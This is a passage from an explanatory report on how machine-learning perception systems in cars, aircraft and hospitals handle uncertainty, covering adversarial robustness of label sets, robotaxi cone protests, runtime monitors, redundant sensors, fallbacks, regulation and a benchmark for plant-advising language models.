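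Sets of labels can grow more abruptly. Suppose the ordinary set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.10, and the detector outputs "pedestrian 0.90, cyclist 0.06, road sign 0.03, plastic bag 0.01".

| Largest change an attacker could make to a probability | Lowest probability included | Labels in the set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | Pedestrian |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | Pedestrian, cyclist |
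| 0.08 | 0.02 | Pedestrian, cyclist, road sign |
| 0.10 | 0 | All four |

The sets are larger for every image, including those that nobody has altered. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness* reports that two later methods, published by Yan and colleagues in 2024, made the sets significantly smaller while keeping the coverage. But the guarantee is only about coverage, so an attacker who can't remove the true label from a robust set may still be able to fill the set with wrong ones.

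The guarantee also covers only very small changes. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, each between 0 and 1. If r is 0.5 and the attacker spreads the change evenly, each value can change by about a third of one brightness step. The attack on ResNet50 that changed each value by 0.9 steps amounts to a distance of about 1.3. A sticker that covers 1,000 pixels and changes their values by half the full range amounts to about 27. Both distances are well over 0.5, so the guarantee from robust conformal prediction with this limit would not cover either attack.

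### Traffic cones in San Francisco

There is little evidence from outside laboratories, and none of the experiments above attacked a system in service. The image attacks changed the numbers that the network receives, so a real attacker would need access to the data between the camera and the network, or a way to cause the same changes through the lens. Saving the image in an ordinary file would erase the smallest change in the ResNet50 table, because such files round each colour value to a whole step. The experiment by Li and colleagues was closer to normal use, because many websites let strangers post comments, but its pages were artificial and nobody carried out the chosen actions.

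The clearest real case required no calculation. In July 2023, Safe Street Rebel, a group opposed to the spread of robotaxis in San Francisco, began putting traffic cones on the hoods of Waymo and Cruise cars. *San Francisco group placing traffic cones on self-driving cars to disable them* (Curry, 2023) reported that a cone disabled the car and forced it to stop. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reported that the group also published a video of the method.

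A reporter from the local news site Mission Local accompanied four members on bicycles one Saturday evening. They met at about 9.30 pm and reached their third and last car at 10.40 pm. Three cars are a small part of the fleet. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, which describes the protesters as anonymous anti-car activists, reports about 100 Waymo cars at any given time and up to 300 Cruise cars at night. The state regulator later voted 3–1 to let both companies carry passengers at all hours.

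Neither company answered KQED's questions about why a cone disables the cars. The software may have detected an obstacle or a blocked sensor, so it is unclear whether this counts as uncertainty in the sense used here. Either way, the protesters targeted the cars' fallback of stopping, so they didn't have to fool the software into a wrong answer.

Attackers can choose when and where cars stop, and can also delay cars they did not attack. In the earlier model of a fleet of 800 cars, remote workers can answer 1,200 requests an hour and normally receive 800. If attackers made 100 of the cars request help six times an hour, requests would rise to 1,300 an hour, and every car that needed help would join a growing queue.

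Engineers can't simply remove the fallback. A car that kept driving with an object on its hood would be harder to sabotage, but it would also keep driving if the object were a person.

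## How do engineers and regulators limit the harm?

Engineers who can't make a system's confidence fully reliable can still limit how the rest of the system uses it. They can substitute cautious values for doubtful ones, add monitors and provide a fallback. All of these can fail too, and regulators mostly leave it to developers to decide what failure rate is acceptable.

### Four ways to use a stated uncertainty

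Groß and colleagues describe four designs for software between a machine-learning component and the planner. Each limits the probability that the planner acts on a value that errs in the dangerous direction, such as an overestimate of the distance to an obstacle ahead.

Suppose the car is travelling at 72 km/h and needs 35 metres to stop. The detector estimates that an obstacle is 45 metres away, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 metres. A simple short-range sensor has established that nothing is closer than 15 metres, so that is the worst case. When nobody is watching the road, the engineers accept a one-in-a-million chance that the obstacle is closer than the distance the planner uses.

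An uncertainty supervisor receives a single value and its uncertainty. Suppose a detector subtracts a fixed margin of 9 metres from its estimate of the distance to an obstacle and reports 36 metres. The chance that the obstacle is closer than 36 metres is about 1 in 290,000, which is too high, so the supervisor replaces the reported distance with the worst case.

A safety margin selector receives the whole distribution of possible distances and chooses the longest one that meets the limit. Here it chooses 35.5 metres, only half a metre less than the value the supervisor rejected.

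The adaptive version of each design adjusts the limit to the situation. Groß and colleagues, for example, accept ten times as much uncertainty when a driver is supervising.

| Design | Accepted chance that the obstacle is closer | Distance the planner uses |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty supervisor | 1 in 1,000,000 | 15 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor, driver watching | 1 in 100,000 | 36 m |
| Safety margin selector | 1 in 1,000,000 | 35.5 m |
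| Adaptive safety margin selector, driver watching | 1 in 100,000 | 36.5 m |

At 15 metres the planner has to assume the car can't stop in time, so the car may swerve. At the other three distances the car can just stop if it brakes at once. The supervisor causes this abrupt change because it either accepts a value or discards it completely, while the margin selector works like a one-sided uncertainty interval.

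Groß and colleagues simulated the designs for a vehicle that follows another at 60 to 80 km/h, reacts within 0.1 seconds and must estimate the friction under the lead vehicle's tyres.

| Method | Average safe following distance |
|---|---|
| Always assume the worst-case friction | 14.7 m |
| One uncertainty estimate, fixed in advance | 13.7 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor | 12.6 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | 12.3 m |
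| Safety margin selector | 10.6 m |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | 10.4 m |

The best design shortened the distance by 29% compared with the worst-case assumption, or by 13% when the reaction time was 0.8 seconds. But the simulation assumed that the stated uncertainties were exactly right, so it measures how much road space good estimates can save, not how well the designs work when the detector makes confident errors. If the obstacle in the example were actually 25 metres away and the detector still gave 45 metres with a standard deviation of 2 metres, both margin selectors would give the planner a distance of more than 35 metres.

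### The circularity objection

Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) object in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* that an adaptive design has to identify the situation correctly, which is generally the same perception problem that made the margin necessary. For example, a car that accepts more uncertainty on an empty road relies on its detector to establish that the road is empty. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the car may reduce its margin just when it needs a larger one.

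The objection is weaker when a simple, reliable sensor can identify the situation. For example, a car can measure its own speed without machine learning, and Fenn and colleagues accept that existing sensors may be enough in specific cases. Engineers can also leave out adaptation without losing much. In the simulation, adapting the limit saved only about 0.3 metres, while using the full distribution instead of a single value saved about 2 metres.

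Fenn and colleagues raise other objections that also apply to the non-adaptive designs. The worst-case value has to come from an independent source, such as the short-range sensor in the example, and for many perception tasks there may be no such value. The designs also need trustworthy uncertainty estimates, which a system that makes confident errors doesn't provide.

Finally, Fenn and colleagues object that reducing a margin to improve performance conflicts with the fail-safe principles behind aircraft regulation. One of these principles requires margins for adverse conditions that nobody has defined or foreseen, so a calculation based on known uncertainties can't justify removing them. Small reductions can also accumulate across an air traffic system until the risk is well above the approved level. They therefore think the designs are unlikely to be acceptable in their current form for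 the more critical aircraft functions. Groß and colleagues argue that always assuming the worst case would make performance unacceptable, especially in low-risk situations. This argument is stronger for a column of lorries than for an airliner, where an unforeseen condition has much worse consequences.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A monitor checks a machine-learning component while it is running and can reject its inputs or outputs. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three kinds and built one of each for a network that finds runways in camera images:

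- An operating-domain monitor checks whether the system is working in the conditions it was designed for. Theirs compares the aircraft's position and orientation with the limits of a normal approach.
- An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data. Theirs measures four properties of each image, including brightness and colour saturation, and flags values that were extremely rare in training.
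- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs that the network is making an error. Theirs compares the network's internal values with those it produced when its detections were correct.

The monitors can catch different problems. The operating-domain monitor accepts a foggy image because fog doesn't change the aircraft's position, but the out-of-distribution monitor may reject it. A clear image from a normal approach should pass both, yet the network can still put the runway in the wrong place, and of the three monitors, only the third might detect that error. The residual check on runway corners described earlier also tests the output for errors.

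Adding monitors also increases needless rejections. If three monitors each independently reject 2% of good images, together they reject 5.9%. Some of these losses are unavoidable, because a monitor for unfamiliar inputs also rejects the unfamiliar images that the network can handle correctly. Dario and colleagues therefore count how many dangerous images a monitor removes, how many it misses and how many safe ones it rejects. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) states that a monitor should ideally increase safety without decreasing availability.

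No monitor can recognise everything unfamiliar. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, explains that a network learns only the features it needs for its training task. If none of the pedestrians in the training images carried anything large, the network may have learned nothing about the space around a person's shoulders. A man carrying a ladder would then produce the same internal values as any other pedestrian. A monitor that reads those values would detect nothing unusual, and the car might pass close enough to hit the ladder.

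Engineers can estimate how often a monitor misses unfamiliar objects by keeping some kinds of object out of the training data and then testing the monitor on them. The estimate is valid only if those objects are typical of the unfamiliar ones the system will encounter in use, which nobody can check beforehand. A monitor that uses machine learning to recognise the operating domain will also make errors.

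### Why monitors can fail together

If two monitors each miss one dangerous case in 10,000, and their failures are independent, together they miss only one in 100 million. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls it naive to multiply failure rates like this, because some situations are hard for any system to interpret. If one dangerous case in 100,000 is so strange that both monitors miss it, the pair's miss rate is at least a thousand times the calculated rate. Engineers can't confirm the lower rate by testing, because they would need hundreds of millions of dangerous cases.

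A detector and its monitor can fail together because they share training data. If the people who labelled the images overlooked wheelchair users, the detector learns to ignore wheelchair users, and a monitor trained on the same images learns that such scenes are normal. A shared camera can also cause joint failures, because dirt on the lens affects every program that uses the image.

A monitor can also depend on the detector's output. Bloomfield and Rushby describe safety software that checks each planned manoeuvre against the car's model of its surroundings. If the detector has missed a pedestrian, the model won't include her, and even error-free software will approve a path straight through her.

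Engineers sometimes want a safety layer to use machine-learning output, because this makes the layer less crude. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives the example of lane detection. A verified obstacle detector can't determine whether an obstacle is in the car's own lane, but a machine-learning function can supply that information. The paper proves that the safety layer keeps its original guarantee if the function whose output it uses is independent of the one it guards against. However, lane and obstacle detection use the same sensor inputs, so engineers still have to consider faults that affect both.

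### Independent sensors

A second sensor of a different type can catch errors that a second program using the same camera would repeat. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) models a car with two sensors, using data not collected from a real vehicle. In its example, hidden and small objects are difficult for one sensor, while dense traffic and distance are difficult for the other.

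Sensors with different weaknesses can still fail together if their difficult conditions coincide. In rush hour, for example, traffic is dense and pedestrians are hidden behind it. Suppose each sensor misses one object in 1,000 in good conditions and one in ten in its own difficult conditions, which occur 10% of the time. Both sensors miss the same object about once in 8,400 cases if their difficult conditions occur independently, but about once in 1,000 if those conditions always coincide.

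The planner also needs a rule for when the sensors disagree. Suppose each sensor independently misses 1% of obstacles and raises a false alarm in 1% of empty scenes. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses only 0.01% of obstacles but brakes in about 2% of empty scenes. If it brakes only when both report one, it misses about 2% of obstacles but brakes in only 0.01% of empty scenes. A second sensor therefore adds information, but engineers still have to choose which failure to reduce most.

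Combining the sensors' outputs can cause new faults. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the changing labels in the Tempe crash partly to software that prioritized first one sensor and then another.

### A safety argument for the fallback

A monitor helps only if the fallback it triggers is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby favour backups that don't use machine learning, because engineers can verify them by conventional methods. This is practical for a drone that must stay within a certain airspace, since an ordinary navigation system can check its position and take over. It is much harder for a car, because simple software can interpret only a little of what happens on a street. Radar-based emergency braking can prevent some kinds of collision, but braking hard too often is dangerous.

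The safety argument therefore has to include how often the car will use the fallback. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a target for self-driving cars of at most one death per billion miles, though they expect the public to demand much better. At an average of 25 mph, a billion miles takes 40 million hours. If one emergency stop in a million causes a death, the car can make at most one such stop every 40 hours and still meet the target, even if nothing else causes deaths. In the earlier example, the detector with long runs of uncertainty had about 82 runs of 15 or more uncertain images per hour. If each of those runs triggered an emergency stop, the car would stop more than 3,000 times as often as the target allows.

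Engineers can reduce use of the crude backup by putting a gentler safety layer in front of it. Nuclear power plants have a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that intervenes if the plant leaves its normal range, and a shutdown system that engineers verify most strictly. In a car, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest, the main system might take an object for a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it, and the backup would brake hard at the last moment. A separate safety layer, which detects only an unidentified obstruction, could change lanes earlier. This layer may use machine learning because it only has to make emergency braking rare, while the backup provides the final guarantee of safety.

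Aircraft engineers can often meet a strict safety requirement by developing the monitor and backup to the highest level of rigour and the complex function to a lower one. Fenn and colleagues doubt that this works as easily with machine learning. The monitor would have to detect every failure of the complex function in all operating conditions, and they consider it unclear whether it can. Engineers also need to check the switch to the backup. If the camera places an aircraft 5 metres higher than the backup does, the autopilot might respond to the sudden change in estimated height with an abrupt manoeuvre.

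Finally, engineers have to consider how many systems may need the same fallback at once, as the San Francisco blackout showed. Hospitals can face the same problem. Suppose a hospital's software reads 500 scans a day and passes 4% of them to a radiologist. At five minutes each, these take 100 minutes a day. If a new scanner produces unfamiliar images and the share rises to 40%, the work takes almost 17 hours. Passing on these scans is correct, but the radiologist can't finish them in a day, so patients with urgent findings may have to wait.

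### What laws, standards and guidance require

The main European and American documents leave the numerical limits on confident errors, abstentions and interval width to the developer.

| Document | Legal force | What it asks for | Who chooses the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Binding, but postponed | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and human oversight | Developer |
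| AI guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency | Guidance | A defined operating domain and a controlled development process | Developer, within limits for the whole aircraft |
| ISO 21448, for road vehicles | Voluntary standard | Control of risks that arise when a function performs badly without being broken | Developer, who has to justify them |
| ISO/PAS 8800, for AI in road vehicles | Voluntary specification | Safety requirements for the AI component and evidence that it meets them | Developer |
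| Guidance on AI medical devices from the FDA, the US regulator | Recommendations | Evidence of performance and clear information about limitations | Developer, subject to the FDA's review of the device |

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to declare a high-risk system's accuracy and the metrics they used to measure it. They must test the system against metrics and probability thresholds that suit its purpose and were defined beforehand. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. The people who oversee a system must be able to override or stop it, and must be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The Act doesn't specifically require a system to state its confidence in each output.

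These duties do not apply yet because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028. The stand-alone group includes AI used in critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Cars and aircraft have their own EU safety laws, and most of the Act's requirements will apply to them only through changes to those laws.

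EASA's guidance focuses on how developers build and check a system. Fenn and colleagues described it in 2023 as a set of candidate objectives for the development process. Dario and colleagues quote its definition of an operating domain, which covers the conditions an AI component is designed to work in, such as weather, location and time of day. Numerical limits come from the rules for the whole aircraft. A failure that would prevent a safe landing must be so unlikely that nobody expects it during the entire life of an aircraft type. Bloomfield and Rushby translate this into about one in a billion flight hours.

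ISO 21448 is relevant to all three failures because it addresses harm from a function that works as designed but isn't good enough. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) uses the standard's terms to analyse safety arguments for machine learning. Burton and Herd found no agreement in industry on which methods are enough to evaluate such a function. They also note that safety arguments combine measurements with expert judgement, so it isn't always clear what level of risk an argument has established. A developer who is free to choose a limit may therefore struggle to prove that the system meets it.

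Regulators can set numerical limits when the task is narrow enough. The rules for satellite-guided landing described earlier include a limit for each of the three failures. But those rules cover one manoeuvre and a technology with years of service records. A single limit for all AI systems would make little sense, since a position error of 50 metres is harmless in cruise but potentially fatal during a landing.

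### The US research agenda

The National Academies also conclude that general performance measures are usually not enough to judge safety, and call for research on measures and safeguards for specific tasks and conditions. They want machine-learning components to give calibrated estimates of their uncertainty, but describe gaps in the methods for this. Although existing methods work well for a single label or number, a self-driving car has to predict the paths of many people and vehicles at once. There is no general way to represent or calibrate the uncertainty of such a prediction, so engineers currently find a separate solution for each case.

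Some of the missing data may be easy to collect. A few seconds after a car predicts where a pedestrian will walk, it can observe where she went, so it could correct its calibration while driving. This wouldn't help with pedestrians the car never detected.

The agenda also calls for better ways to evaluate whole systems in use, not just the machine-learning component. It proposes no numerical limits on confident errors or abstentions.

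### Judging advice to plant operators

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a test for language models that advise the operators of industrial plants. The white paper, by researchers at the company Refiant and Imperial College London, contains no results for any model.

The test judges the action a model recommends separately from its diagnosis. For example, a model may correctly recognise that a chemical reactor is losing cooling, but recommend a step that relies on a faulty flow reading or that it isn't authorised to propose. The advice must pass five checks, covering the completeness of the record, the evidence, the model's understanding of the hazard, its authority and procedures, and the physical consequences. Advice that fails any check gets no overall score, so a good explanation can't compensate for a dangerous action.

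When a model lacks sufficient evidence or authority, it can pass the test by recommending that the operator verify a reading, hold the current state or call someone with more authority. The check on physical consequences also covers unsafe delay, so a model can fail for advising the operator to wait while a reactor overheats. The test can therefore penalise both confident errors and abstaining for too long.

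Misra and colleagues recommend reporting calibration, but a badly calibrated model can still pass all five of the test's checks. The test also evaluates one recommendation at a time and sets no limit on how often a model may refer decisions to a person. The first release covers a stirred-tank reactor and a distillation column. The same team wrote the rules for both, and if those rules contain a wrong safety limit, dangerous advice can pass the test.
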